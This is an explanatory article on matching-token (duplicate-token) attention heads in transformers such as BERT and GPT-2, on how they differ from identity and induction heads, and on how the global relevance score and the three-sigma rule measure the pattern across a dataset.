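# Matching-token attention heads: how transformers attend to repeated tokens, and how to measure whether the pattern holds across a dataset

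## Attention heads and what it means to match a token

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Components called attention heads move information from one token to another, and a model can have hundreds of them. In plots of where each head attends, some heads show much of their attention running between identical tokens, so that each "photo" in a document attends to the other "photo"s. A head with this pattern is called a matching-token head.

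Seeing the pattern in a few documents does not show whether it holds across a whole dataset. It also does not show whether the model uses the pattern, since a head can attend to a token with little effect on the model's output.

### How a head distributes its attention

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens from a fixed list, the vocabulary. Each vocabulary entry has a number. In GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, " the" is entry 262 and " is" is entry 318, as *Let’s Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025) shows. The model stores a vector (a list of numbers) for each entry. It adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the text, and the sum is the input to the first layer.

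Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer and defined the attention that its heads compute. At every position a head multiplies the current vector by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value. The query at position *i* and the key at position *j* together produce a score. This is the dot product of the two vectors (multiply them entry by entry and add up the results), divided by the square root of their length *d*. A function called the softmax then converts the scores into attention weights:

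$$\alpha_{i,j} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

The exponentials keep the weights from being negative, and the division makes the weights for position *i* add up to 1. The head then uses these weights to average the values at all positions, multiplies the result by one more matrix, and adds it to the vector at position *i*.

The weights form the attention matrix, which has one row for each position that attends and one column for each position that can receive attention. Each row sums to 1, so more weight on one token leaves less for the others.

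In the sentence "the photo shows the dog and the photo is old", with each word as one token, "photo" appears at positions 2 and 8. Suppose a head at position 8 can attend to positions 1 through 8, and that the score is 5 for position 2 and 0 for the rest. The exponential of 5 is about 148 and the exponential of 0 is 1, so position 2 receives 148/(148 + 7), or about 95% of the attention. A fairly modest gap in scores can therefore produce the near-total concentration that researchers notice in plots.

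Each layer of a transformer has several heads. The smaller of the two versions of Google's BERT model (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018, *BERT*) has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 in total, and so does GPT-2 small. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) showed that the heads in a layer work independently and add their outputs together. It also showed that where a head attends, which its QK matrix governs, is separable from what it copies from there, which its OV matrix governs. It therefore makes sense to study heads one at a time. Researchers label them by layer and number, counting both from zero, so head 3.0 is head 0 of layer 3.

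### Whole-text models and left-to-right models

In BERT, every position can attend to every other position, before or after it. This suits BERT's training, in which Google hid some of the tokens in a text and had the model predict them from the tokens on both sides. GPT-2 predicts the next token, so each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. Otherwise, the model could see the token it has to predict. Hugging Face's *GPT-2* documentation calls this attention unidirectional, or causal.

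To enforce the one-way restriction, the model replaces the score of every later position with minus infinity before the softmax. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so those positions receive no attention. Vaswani and colleagues used this mask in the half of their model that generates text. It lets each position attend to itself and every earlier position, as GPT-2's mask does.

In BERT, the two "photo"s in the example can attend to each other. In GPT-2, the second can attend to the first, but the first has no earlier copy to attend to. "Photo" occurs twice in the sentence and "the" three times, so if all three "the"s count as the same token, there are eight ways for a token to attend to another copy of itself in BERT and four in GPT-2. A matching-token head in a left-to-right model is called a duplicate-token head. *Talking Heads* (2024) defines it as a head that, in the text "A B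 A", attends from the second "A" to the first.

At the first "photo", the row of attention weights must still sum to 1, so such a head has to attend to something. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual targets, called attention sinks. In BERT, these are punctuation and the special marker tokens that the model adds at the start of each input and after each sentence or passage. In left-to-right models, the sink is mostly the first token. One hypothesis is that a head attends to a sink when its own function does not apply. The primer reviews measurements that support this, at least in part. The value vectors at markers, periods and commas tend to be small, so even a large weight on them adds little to the head's output.

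A matching-token head may therefore attend to non-matching tokens for much of a document. High attention on a period or on the first token does not count against the pattern if the current token has no other copy to attend to.

### Four heads at the second "photo"

Several other kinds of head produce regular plots, and some are easy to mistake for a matching-token head. Four kinds would attend as follows from the second "photo" in the example.

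| Kind of head | Where it attends from the second "photo" (position 8) |
|---|---|
| Matching-token head | The first "photo" (position 2) |
| Identity head | The same "photo" (position 8) |
| Previous-token head | The "the" just before it (position 7) |
| Induction head | "shows" (position 3), which followed the first "photo" |

The identity head causes the most trouble because every token matches itself. Any measurement that counts all pairs of equal tokens, including each token's pair with itself, will give an identity head a high value even though the head detects no repetition. Head 4.7 in GPT-2 small is an example of this confusion. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, classify it as an identity head, while *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) lists it as a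 "weak/non-standard duplicate token head".

One head can also mix the two behaviours. Suppose a head's scores depended only on which token is at each position. The two "photo"s would then have the same key, so position 8 would give them equal weight. If both scored 5 and the other six positions scored 0, each "photo" would get about 49% of the weight. To favour the earlier copy over the current one, a head needs more information, such as position.

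Previous-token heads are simpler. They attend one token back, whatever the tokens are. They would match tokens only by coincidence, when a token is immediately repeated, as in "very very good".

An induction head depends on repetition, but it attends to the token just after the earlier match. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) explains how two heads in different layers produce this pattern. A previous-token head in an earlier layer copies information about "photo" into the position of "shows". When "photo" appears again, the induction head uses that information to find "shows", attends to it, and makes "shows" more likely as the next token. Here the prediction would be wrong, since the sentence continues with "is". Induction works better when a longer phrase repeats, as in the paper's example, "The cat sat on the mat. The cat …", where induction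 heads promote "sat on the mat".

Duplicate-token heads and induction heads can serve the same task. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) studied how GPT-2 small picks the next name in a text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John", while induction heads attend to "went", the token after the first "John". Both groups pass on the information that the name has occurred before. So a model may detect a repeated token without attention between the two copies, and a search for matching-token heads will miss some components that respond to repetition.

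The categories seem to pick out different heads, at least in GPT-2 small. In *The Anxiety of Influence*, Balogh (2026) ran a separate test for each behaviour on all 144 of the model's heads. Three heads, all in the first two layers, passed a test for attending to earlier copies of a token. Another 11 were previous-token heads, and 16 were induction heads, the earliest of them in layer 5. No head fell into more than one group.

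### When two tokens count as the same

*Human Guided Exploitation of Interpretable Attention Patterns in Summarization and Topic Segmentation* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) treats two positions as matching only if they hold the same vocabulary number. Its global relevance score, which measures how much of a head's attention falls on matching pairs across a dataset, counts only tokens that occur at least twice in a document. This definition is easy to compute and requires no judgement about what a word means. But vocabulary entries differ from words in several ways.

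Spaces are one cause. The comments in Hugging Face's *Source code for transformers.tokenization_gpt2* explain that GPT-2's tokenizer treats a space as part of the token after it, so a word gets a different entry at the very start of a text, where no space precedes it. The example sentence opens with "the" and later has " the" twice, so only the last two match for GPT-2. All three match for BERT because its tokenizer discards the spaces.

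Capital letters have a similar effect. In GPT-2's vocabulary, "hello" and "Hello" are separate entries, so a word that opens one sentence and recurs in the middle of another does not count as repeated. The uncased version of BERT avoids this by converting the text to lower case first. Neither tokenizer converts inflected words to a common form. If "photo" and "photos" each have an entry, "photos" does not count as a repeat of "photo".

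A tokenizer's limited vocabulary (BERT's has 30,000 entries) cannot hold every word, so the tokenizer builds the missing longer or rarer words from pieces. GPT-2's tokenizer, for example, splits "Tokenization" into entries 30,642 and 1,634. If the word reappears after a space or with a lowercase first letter, it may split differently, and the strict definition could miss part or all of the repeat. The definition can also produce false matches, because an unrelated word whose split ends in entry 1,634 would match the second half of "Tokenization".

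Some heads seem to operate on whole words rather than single tokens. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) gives an example from Llama-2-7b, whose tokenizer splits "windowpane" into three pieces. When the model is about to copy the word, ordinary induction heads attend to its first piece, while another group of heads attends to its last. A score that compares single tokens is not designed to detect this word-level behaviour.

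Many repeated tokens are ones a reader would hardly notice. In the example sentence, five of the ten positions hold a repeated token if all the "the"s match, and three of those five are "the". In a long article, almost every comma and period has many copies. The strict definition treats these repeats the same as the two "photo"s, and it also counts "bank" in "river bank" and "bank loan" as the same token. A head could score well mostly by matching commas, which would be a different finding from one about "photo", and probably a less interesting one. Balogh's main test deliberately leaves such tokens out. It uses sentences in which a content word appears twice, as in "The doctor examined the patient and the doctor prescribed medicine".

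When the same test replaces the second "doctor" with "physician", the results suggest that heads differ in how strictly they match tokens. In GPT-2 small, head 0.5 gave a synonym about 1% of the attention it gave a true repeat, while head 1.11 gave a synonym 29%. Attention between identical tokens is called exact match, and attention between different tokens with similar meanings is called semantic match. A single head can show both, in different proportions.

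### Three names

Three research communities named this behaviour separately. Li and colleagues found it in BERT-based models that summarize documents or divide them into topics, and called it "matching token". Wang and colleagues, who work in mechanistic interpretability (the attempt to reverse-engineer what a network computes), called the heads "duplicate token heads". Balogh later named the behaviour "membership testing", arguing that the heads detect whether a token belongs to the set of tokens so far. Two of the three heads in Balogh's category (0.1 and 0.5) are also among the duplicate-token heads that Yamagiwa and colleagues list for the same model, although Balogh presents the category as new.

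The third community studies search engines. *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25* (Lu, Chen and Eickhoff, 2025) examined a cross-encoder, a ranking model that reads a query and a document together and outputs one relevance score. It found 13 "Matching Heads", in which tokens attend strongly to their duplicates and mildly to tokens of similar meaning, so the term is somewhat broader than "duplicate token head". *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?* (Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues, 2026) studied three such models and found that heads in the early to middle layers matched copies of the same token in query and document, while heads in the last layers matched tokens with similar meanings in context.

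## Finding the pattern by looking at attention maps

An attention map shows a head's attention matrix on one text, with each cell shaded according to its attention weight. Some heads produce the same shape on almost any text. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod et al., 2023) includes maps in which a previous-token head appears as a line just below the main diagonal, because every token attends one place back.

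Token matching has no fixed shape on an attention map. For the sentence "the photo shows the dog and the photo is old", a matching-token head in BERT would produce dark cells at row 2, column 8 and row 8, column 2 for the two "photo" tokens. The three "the" tokens would add more dark cells. In GPT-2, only the cells below the diagonal would remain. Another sentence would have dark cells in different places, so a viewer has to read the tokens along the edges of the map to notice that the cells mark matching tokens.

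The cells line up only when a whole phrase repeats. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used the text "Mr. Dursley, Mrs. Dursley, Dudley Dursley", in which each "Dursley" becomes three tokens. Induction heads produce short diagonal stripes on this text because each piece of the name attends to the piece that followed its earlier copy. A duplicate-token head would produce nearly the same stripes one column further left, so the two are easy to confuse in a small plot.

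The size of the maps is also a problem. A 512-token document gives a map of 262,144 cells, and BERT produces 144 such maps. Many tools therefore let the user pick one token and see only where it attends, which is a single row of the map.

### Early surveys of BERT

*Deconstructing BERT* (Vig, 2019) was an early catalogue of BERT's attention patterns. Vig adapted an existing tool that draws lines between tokens, with thicker lines for larger attention weights, and listed six patterns. In one, tokens attended to identical or related words anywhere in the input. In another, they attended only to such words in the other of two sentences. The example was "I went to the store. At the store, I bought fresh strawberries." In one head, the first "store" attended mostly to itself and to the second "store". In another, the second "store" attended mostly to the first.

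The head that linked the two sentences is the clearer case of matching, because the other head also attended to the token's own position, as an identity head does. Vig found the other head's pattern less distinct than some of the rest, with attention spread over many words. Vig also left open what "related" meant, which could include synonyms or different words for the same thing. The interpretations were preliminary, Vig said, comparing data visualizations to Rorschach tests.

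Two more systematic surveys followed that year, and neither had a category for attention between identical tokens. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) averaged attention over 1,000 Wikipedia passages. The general patterns it described were attention to neighbouring tokens, to separators and punctuation, and broadly across the text.

Clark and colleagues came closest to studying token matching when they tested heads on coreference, the task of finding an earlier mention of the same person or thing. For each mention, they checked whether a head attended most to the main word of a correct earlier mention. The best head was right 65% of the time, compared with 52% for a rule that picks the nearest mention with the same main word. The gap suggests that the head does more than match identical words, and they thought it might also match synonyms.

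In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) sorted attention maps by shape. They labelled about 400 by hand and trained an image classifier to label the rest. The classes were vertical stripes, diagonals, a mix of the two, blocks, and "heterogeneous", which covered everything else and held between 32% and 61% of the maps, depending on the task. A matching-token head would belong in the heterogeneous class, along with every other head whose map changes with the text.

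Yet Kovaleva and colleagues did find token matching when they disabled heads one at a time, by making their attention uniform, and measured the effect on performance. Heads 3.0 and 1.11 stood out in two versions of BERT, one trained to rate how similar two sentences are and the other to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On random inputs, these heads' attention maps showed high weights on words that appeared in both sentences. Comparing two sentences word by word is a sensible strategy for both tasks.

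The same experiment showed that a head with a clear pattern may have little effect on accuracy. Two other heads linked words that belong together in meaning, such as "he" and "agitated" in "He was becoming agitated". Disabling either one did not reduce accuracy on any of the tasks.

### From important heads to "photo"

*T3-Vis* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) is an interface for examining transformers. One panel is a grid with a block for each head, showing either the head's importance for the task or a small attention map, for one document or averaged over the dataset. When the user selects a head, opens a document and clicks a token, the interface shades the other tokens by how much attention each receives. Other panels help the user choose documents, and another control lets the user remove a head and see what changes. In a focus group of 20 researchers, much of the praise was for how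 the tool displays attention in long documents, where drawing lines between tokens works less well.

The importance score estimates how much the model's error would change without the head. It uses gradients, which give the change in error for a small change in each weight. If a weight *w* has gradient *g*, setting it to zero changes the error by roughly −*gw*. This is a first-order Taylor expansion, and T3-Vis applies it to all the weights of a head together. The method takes little compute because it doesn't require removing each of the 144 heads in turn. But removing a whole head is a large change, so the score is only an approximation.

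The group first tried the tool on BERTSum, a version of BERT that summarizes a news article by choosing sentences from it. They examined the attention heads starting with the most important and noticed that almost all the attention from the token "victim" went to other occurrences of "victim". They saw the same behaviour in RoBERTaSum, a summarizer based on a different pretrained model.

Li and colleagues then made the search into a procedure. They applied it to BERTSum and to Cross-Segment BERT, which reads the text on either side of a point and decides whether the topic changes there. It had four steps:

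1. Score every head on the validation set (documents held back from training) and keep the three most important in each layer. For BERTSum, that leaves 36 of 144 heads.
2. Choose five validation documents at random for each task.
3. Open them in T3-Vis and examine where tokens attend, covering fewer than half the tokens in each document.
4. Keep a pattern as a candidate if it helps with the task and occurs consistently among the relevant tokens.

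The pattern also had to be expressible as a predicate, a yes-or-no condition on a pair of tokens, such as "these are the same token." At this stage, the main evidence that a pattern helped with the task was that it appeared in an important head.

The search took less than an hour per task. In one of the BERTSum examples, the token "photo" attended mostly to its other occurrences. In both models, Li and colleagues also found attention within the same stretch of text, such as a sentence, and attention to the token just before or after.

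Heads that attended to punctuation or special markers mostly fell outside the top three, so Li and colleagues set them aside. The team found no interpretable pattern in some important heads, and repeated a suggestion from earlier work that such heads may perform complex operations together with others. Their list therefore covers only the patterns that people could recognize and describe.

They considered skipping the human step and scoring a list of predefined patterns, but objected that the number of possible patterns is unlimited and that a person can notice one nobody would have thought to list.

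### Matches that are looser than they look

A newer tool from the AI company Anthropic gives the viewer much more information. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) uses it to examine heads in Claude Haiku 3.5, one of the company's language models. The tool, also called HeadVis, groups text examples by the strongest attention weight in each and colours every token by the most attention it gives to any other token. It can also break an attention score down into the features that contribute to it, which are directions in the model's internal vectors that often have a recognizable meaning.

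One head looked at first like an ordinary induction head. But in a poem, it attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", even though "gleam" had not appeared earlier. The features showed that the head was matching the "ee" sound at the ends of lines. Luger and colleagues found other heads that matched words across languages, matched opposites, matched "aunt" with "uncle", or matched the first item of one list with the first item of another.

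These are all induction heads, so they attend to what followed the match rather than the match itself. But a matching-token head could also match tokens that are only similar in sound or meaning. Exact repeats match in sound and meaning too, so a document in which most matches are exact repeats would not show which kind of match the head responds to. Testing this requires a document with tokens that are similar but not identical.

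*Self-attention vector output similarities reveal how machines pay attention* (Halevi, Tzach and colleagues, 2025) compares the output vectors that a BERT head produces at different positions. In the last layer, nearly all the heads have similar attention maps, with vertical stripes at commas and periods, but their outputs differ. One head's outputs were similar for identical tokens across the whole input, such as two occurrences of "airport". In the same text, the head also paired "airports" with "airport", and "from" with "to".

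Similar outputs are weaker evidence of matching than attention between the tokens. If two copies of "airport" both attend to the same comma, the head will give them similar outputs even though neither attends to the other. The results of Halevi and colleagues are therefore a reason to look for matching in that head, but they do not establish that it occurs there.

A head can attend between identical tokens but serve another function. One head in Claude Haiku 3.5 attends from each line break to an earlier one. Its function there is to compute the length of the current line. The same head attends from "776" to "1" in "1776", which the tokenizer splits in two, and from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". On a text with many line breaks and few dates or long words, it could look like a matching-token head.

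Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, object to the practice of choosing some inputs, finding a head that matters on them and naming it after what it does there. The "repeated token head" is one of their examples. They argue that a growing list of names hides how heads relate to one another. They also argue that one head may have several functions, and the line-break head supports this. It does not show that every name is wrong, since some heads may do little besides what their names describe.

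### Positions and tokens

An attention map labels each position with its original token, but after the first layer the vector at that position also contains information from elsewhere in the text. In a text about a trip to Zambia, Luger and colleagues found that one head gave 0.87 of the attention from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a". An earlier head had copied information about Zambia into the position of that "a", and the later head tends to link a place with something that does not fit it. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08.

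*Telling BERT's full story* (2020) compared BERT's attention maps with estimates of how much each input token contributed to the result. The vertical and diagonal patterns in the maps faded in the estimates, but the block pattern remained visible.

Attention between two occurrences of "photo" is easiest to interpret in the first layers, where each vector still mostly represents its own token. In later layers, one occurrence may attend to the other because they share something else, such as a similar context.

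### Handing the inspection to a model

Two 2026 projects examined attention maps automatically instead of relying on a human viewer. In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) treated the maps as images. They trained a vision model on 72 million maps from models that write code, hiding half of each map and having the vision model fill in the missing parts. They then grouped maps that the vision model represented in similar ways. There were groups for diagonals, vertical lines and repeating squares, but none for identical tokens.

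This is not evidence that such heads are rare in those models, because the vision model received the maps without the text. It could recognize a diagonal that had moved, but the dark cells of a matching-token head may have nothing in common except their tokens. The squares disappeared when Katzy and colleagues gave the code models random tokens. The loss of repetition could explain this, but so could the loss of many other regularities in the code.

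In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) gave a language model a summary of each head's strongest weights, including the tokens involved, and asked it to write a Python program that predicts the attention map from the text alone. The rule "attend to other copies of this token" is easy to write as a program. They scored each program on new texts by how much its predicted map overlapped with the real one. To calculate the overlap, they took the smaller and larger of the two weights in every cell, then divided the sum of the smaller weights by the sum of the larger ones.

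The best programs for the heads in GPT-2 small had an average overlap of 69%. Programs fitted BERT less well, and some predicted structure that was not there, such as a diagonal. For 95.8% of the GPT-2 heads, the best program was one the language model had written for a different head. A plausible description based on a sample of a head's maps is therefore often not the best one available, and people who inspect maps may have the same problem.

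### Five documents

Li and colleagues examined five of the 13,368 news articles in their summarization validation set. If a head showed a pattern in only half of all articles, it would show it in all five about 3% of the time. That is unlikely for any one head, but more likely to happen at least once among the 36 heads they examined. If the pattern held in 80% of articles, the chance for a single head would be about one in three. Five articles are enough to suggest a pattern, but too few to tell whether it always holds or only usually does.

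The choice of tokens may matter as much as the number of documents. Someone who examines fewer than half the tokens may well choose words like "victim" and "photo" rather than commas, which a head can treat differently. Even a large collection of examples can leave an unexpected gap. The head that links "776" to "1" appeared to cover every year from 1000 to 1999, but when Luger and colleagues varied the year in a fixed sentence, it attended strongly only up to 1986.

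Li and colleagues used the global relevance score to measure a pattern in every head across the whole validation set, to check that it was not an accident of the five documents they had seen.

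## Measuring the pattern across a dataset: the global relevance score

T3-Vis can average a head's attention maps over a whole dataset, but matching tokens appear at different positions in each document, so the average hides the pattern. The global relevance score (GR) of Li and colleagues instead adds up the attention between matching tokens within each document, wherever they appear, and then averages these sums over documents.

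### The formula

For a pattern *P* and a head *h*, the score is

$$GR(P,h) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{|x|}\sum_{j=1}^{|x|}\alpha_{i,j}^{(x,h)}\cdot \mathbb{1}_{P(x_i,x_j)}}{|x|}$$

Here *X* is the dataset and |*X*| is the number of documents in it. For a document *x*, |*x*| is its length in tokens and $x_i$ is the token at position *i*. The weight $\alpha_{i,j}^{(x,h)}$ is the attention from position *i* to position *j* under head *h* in document *x*. The indicator $\mathbb{1}_P$ equals 1 if the predicate *P* is true of the two tokens and 0 otherwise.

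For each document *x*, we add up the attention weights of all pairs of positions that satisfy the predicate, then divide by the number of tokens, |*x*|. Each row of the attention matrix sums to 1, so the whole matrix sums to |*x*|, and the division gives the share of the head's attention that fits the pattern. GR is the average of these shares over all documents and always lies between 0 and 1.

Any pattern that a predicate can express fits into this formula. For a previous-token head, the predicate is true when *j* = *i* − 1. For attention within a sentence, it is true when both positions are in the same sentence. For the matching-token pattern, Li and colleagues use a predicate with two conditions:

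$$x_i = x_j \quad\text{and}\quad n(x_i) \geq 2$$

where $n(x_i)$ is the number of times that the token occurs in the document. A pair of positions counts only if both hold the same vocabulary entry and that entry occurs at least twice.

Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, had already used a measure of this form for grammar. They calculated what share of each GPT-2 head's attention connects words in a grammatical relation, such as a verb and its subject. They pooled the attention of the whole dataset before dividing, so long texts counted for more, whereas GR gives every document the same weight. If a head's share is 0.6 in a 100-token document and 0.2 in a 500-token one, GR is 0.4, while pooling gives 160/600, or about 0.27. Both methods are valid, but GR is better for testing whether a pattern holds in a typical document.

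### Tokens that occur once

The frequency condition excludes tokens that occur only once, since they match nothing but themselves. If they counted, an identity head would score 1 on every text, even one with no repeated tokens. With the condition, every head correctly scores 0 on a text without repeats.

The condition does not remove the self-matches of repeated tokens. "Photo" occurs twice, so it passes the frequency test, and the printed formula allows *i* and *j* to be the same position. The formula therefore counts the attention from each "photo" to itself as well as to the other one.

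### The ten-token sentence

The calculations here apply the formula from the paper by Li and colleagues to the sentence "the photo shows the dog and the photo is old", which is short enough to score by hand. They treat each word as one token and count all three "the"s as the same. The paper does not include these calculations or the variants of the formula derived from them.

Five of the ten positions hold a repeated token: three "the"s and two "photo"s. The rows for "shows", "dog", "and", "is" and "old" add nothing, wherever those tokens attend. Each of the other five rows can add at most 1, so the highest possible score is 5/10, or 0.5.

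A head with uniform attention gives every position a weight of 0.1. The "the"s form 3 × 3 = 9 matching pairs and the "photo"s form 2 × 2 = 4, including self-matches. The weights on these pairs sum to 13 × 0.1 = 1.3, and dividing by 10 gives a score of 0.13. A head can therefore get about a quarter of the maximum score even if its attention doesn't depend on the text.

A perfect matcher, which attends only to other copies of a token when there are any, scores 0.5. An identity head gets the same score, because each of the five repeated tokens attends fully to itself and the formula counts that weight.

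The formula works better if it leaves out the diagonal (the cells where a position attends to itself) and divides by the number of repeated tokens, here 5, instead of the length of the document. The table shows how each change affects the results for four heads. The last head is the mixed kind described earlier (a score of 5 for identical tokens and 0 for the rest), which splits its attention almost evenly among all copies of a token, including the current one.

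| Head | As printed | Without the diagonal | As printed, divided by 5 | Without the diagonal, divided by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform attention | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Perfect matcher | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Identity head | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Mixed head | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.98 | 0.59 |

Leaving out the diagonal is the most important change for identifying matching-token heads. It lowers the identity head's score to 0 and leaves the perfect matcher's score unchanged. It also shows that about two fifths of the mixed head's score came from tokens attending to themselves.

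The printed formula measures how much of the head's overall behavior on this dataset is token matching. Dividing by the number of repeated tokens instead measures how much attention goes to matching tokens when there is something to match. This second score is easier to compare between datasets because its maximum is always 1, but it doesn't show how often tokens repeat. A document with a single repeated pair counts as much as one with 300 repeated tokens, and a document with none has to be left out.

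The version in the last column, reported with the share of tokens that are repeated, is therefore the most informative for deciding whether a head attends to other copies of a token. The diagonal is still worth reporting as a separate number. Yamagiwa and colleagues make this separation for GPT-2 small, scoring identity heads by the average of the diagonal cells and duplicate-token heads by another measure.

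Another variant averages the attention weight over matching pairs, but it behaves differently from all of these. Luger and colleagues score induction heads in Claude Haiku 3.5 this way, by averaging the weight on pairs in ordinary text that fit literal copying. For token matching, that average would fall as a token became more common. In the ten-token sentence, a perfect matching head gives each "photo" pair a weight of 1, but each "the" divides its attention between two others, so each "the" pair gets 0.5. In an article with 25 "the"s, each "the" pair would get 1/24, although the head would be matching just as well.

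### Which version did Li and colleagues use?

The paper's prose doesn't quite match its formula. The prose describes a token attending to *other* appearances of itself, which suggests leaving out the diagonal, but the formula includes it. According to the prose, Li and colleagues also consider only tokens that appear at least twice, which could mean dividing by the number of such tokens, but the formula divides by the full length.

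An earlier version of the paper has the same predicate and also includes a mask for building the pattern into new models. In the accompanying text, a repeated token attends only to other occurrences of itself, but the mask's formula also lets it attend to its own position. So the group wrote "other occurrences" at least once for a condition that included the current one, and probably did the same with GR. The T3-Vis paper does not define the score, so it does not settle either question. The printed formula, with the diagonal and the full length, is the most likely reading.

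The diagonal may make little difference for most heads, since Clark and colleagues found that most heads in BERT put little attention on the current token. But the heads that matter here are the few with the highest scores, and these could include a strong identity head.

### Left-to-right models

GR was designed for BERT-based models, and some of its values change in a model like GPT-2, where tokens can't attend to later positions. In the ten-token sentence, only positions 4, 7 and 8 have an earlier copy to attend to. Without the diagonal, the maximum score is therefore 0.3 instead of 0.5, and uniform attention over the visible positions scores about 0.07.

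Including the diagonal makes the printed formula harder to interpret. Position 1 can attend only to itself, so its weight there is always 1. Because its token, "the", is repeated, this position alone adds 0.1 to every head's score. A head with uniform attention scores 0.27.

Attention sinks add to the problem. A head that always attends to the first token would score 0.3 on this sentence, since the second and third "the" would both attend to a "the". Even without the diagonal, it would score 0.2, two thirds of the maximum. (GPT-2's real tokenizer would remove this particular match because of how it handles spaces.) Vig and Belinkov found that 57% of the attention in GPT-2 small went to the first token on average, and over 97% in some heads.

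They left this attention out and calculated each head's share from the remainder. Doing the same with GR would stop a sink from hiding a real pattern. However, a head with 97% of its attention on the first token would then be judged on the other 3%, which may have little effect. Reporting the size of the remainder alongside the score would make such cases visible.

### The three-sigma rule

To decide whether to keep a pattern, Li and colleagues calculated its GR for every head, then took the mean and standard deviation of the scores. They kept the pattern if at least one head scored more than three standard deviations above the mean, which is known as the three-sigma rule. The rule's behaviour is easy to work out for BERT, which has 144 heads.

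Suppose *k* heads all have the same score *a* and the other heads score 0. The mean is *ka*/144 and the standard deviation is

$$\sigma = \frac{a\sqrt{k(144-k)}}{144}$$

Subtract the mean from *a*, divide by σ, and each of the *k* heads turns out to lie

$$\sqrt{\frac{144-k}{k}}$$

standard deviations above the mean. With one such head, the distance is about 12. With 14 heads, it is 3.05, and the pattern passes. With 15, it is 2.93, and the pattern fails. So a pattern can fail the test by being too common, which is odd for a test of whether the pattern is general.

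No more than 14 of BERT's heads can pass the threshold for a single pattern, whatever their scores are. Cantelli's inequality implies that at most a tenth of any set of numbers can lie three or more standard deviations above the set's mean.

The result also doesn't depend on the score *a*. If all the other heads have a GR of 0, a single head with a GR of 0.01 passes as easily as one with 0.5. The rule detects heads that are unusual for the model, but these heads may still give very little attention to matching tokens.

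It has the advantage of cancelling any background score that the text gives equally to every head, such as the 0.13 that uniform attention would produce on the ten-token sentence. This works because adding the same amount to every head's score changes neither the differences between heads nor the standard deviation. The result compares heads in the same model on the same documents, which is a sensible way to find candidates.

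Random variation between documents is unlikely to explain why a head passes. If a head's share had a standard deviation of 0.1 across the 13,368 validation articles, the standard error of its average would be under 0.001. A more serious concern is that the head may be unusual for some reason other than token matching.

### What the scores showed

The matching-token pattern passed in both summarization and topic segmentation, as did attention within a sentence or context and attention to the token just before or after. Li and colleagues report that several heads had a high GR for matching tokens, but they do not give the number.

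They present the scores as a heatmap, a grid in which colour shows each head's GR, with one high-scoring head labelled for each pattern. They give no table of values, so a reader can see that some heads stand out, but not whether the best one puts 20% or 45% of its attention on matching tokens. They also don't report what share of the articles' tokens are repeated, so even an exact GR would be hard to compare with its maximum possible value.

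The three patterns were present in over half of the important heads, or at least 19 of the 36 for BERTSum. The paper does not break this figure down by pattern. If a head had to pass the three-sigma rule to be counted, at most 14 of the 36 could have been counted for token matching, and the true number may be much smaller.

Li and colleagues then looked at the importance scores of the heads that scored high for matching tokens. These heads stood out more in the summarizer than in the topic model. Li and colleagues took this as a sign that token matching is especially important for summarization. In an earlier version of the paper, they had called the pattern critical for the task. The softer wording in the final version (EMNLP, December 2022) is closer to what the evidence supports, because an importance score is for a whole head, and a head may do several things.

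They also trained BERTSum with three random seeds and compared the attention of the resulting models. The average Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is 0 when they are identical, was 0.01. The pattern is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one training run on the summarization data. But all three runs started from the same pretrained BERT, which could already have had the matching heads.

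Pretraining from scratch is a harder test of whether particular heads always take the same role. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, trained a small language model six times with different seeds on a task that required finding a code word earlier in the text. All six models learned the task, but each used different heads. Token matching may well also move to other heads in a BERT retrained from scratch.

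### Commas, "the" and rare words

Because GR weights a token by how often it occurs, common tokens can outweigh "photo" by a wide margin.

In a 500-token article with 25 "the"s, 25 commas, 20 periods and 5 "photo"s, a head that perfectly matches only "the", commas and periods would score 70/500, or 0.14. A head that perfectly matches only "photo" would score 5/500, or 0.01. The second head fits the published example, but its score would be easy to miss among those of 144 heads.

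Punctuation can also raise the score of a head that doesn't match tokens. Clark and colleagues found that heads in BERT's last layers often attend to periods and commas. Suppose a head spreads all its attention evenly over the 45 punctuation marks in the article, whatever the current token is. When the current token is a comma, 25/45 of the attention falls on commas, and when it is a period, 20/45 falls on periods. These rows give the head a GR of about 0.046, more than four times that of the perfect "photo" matcher.

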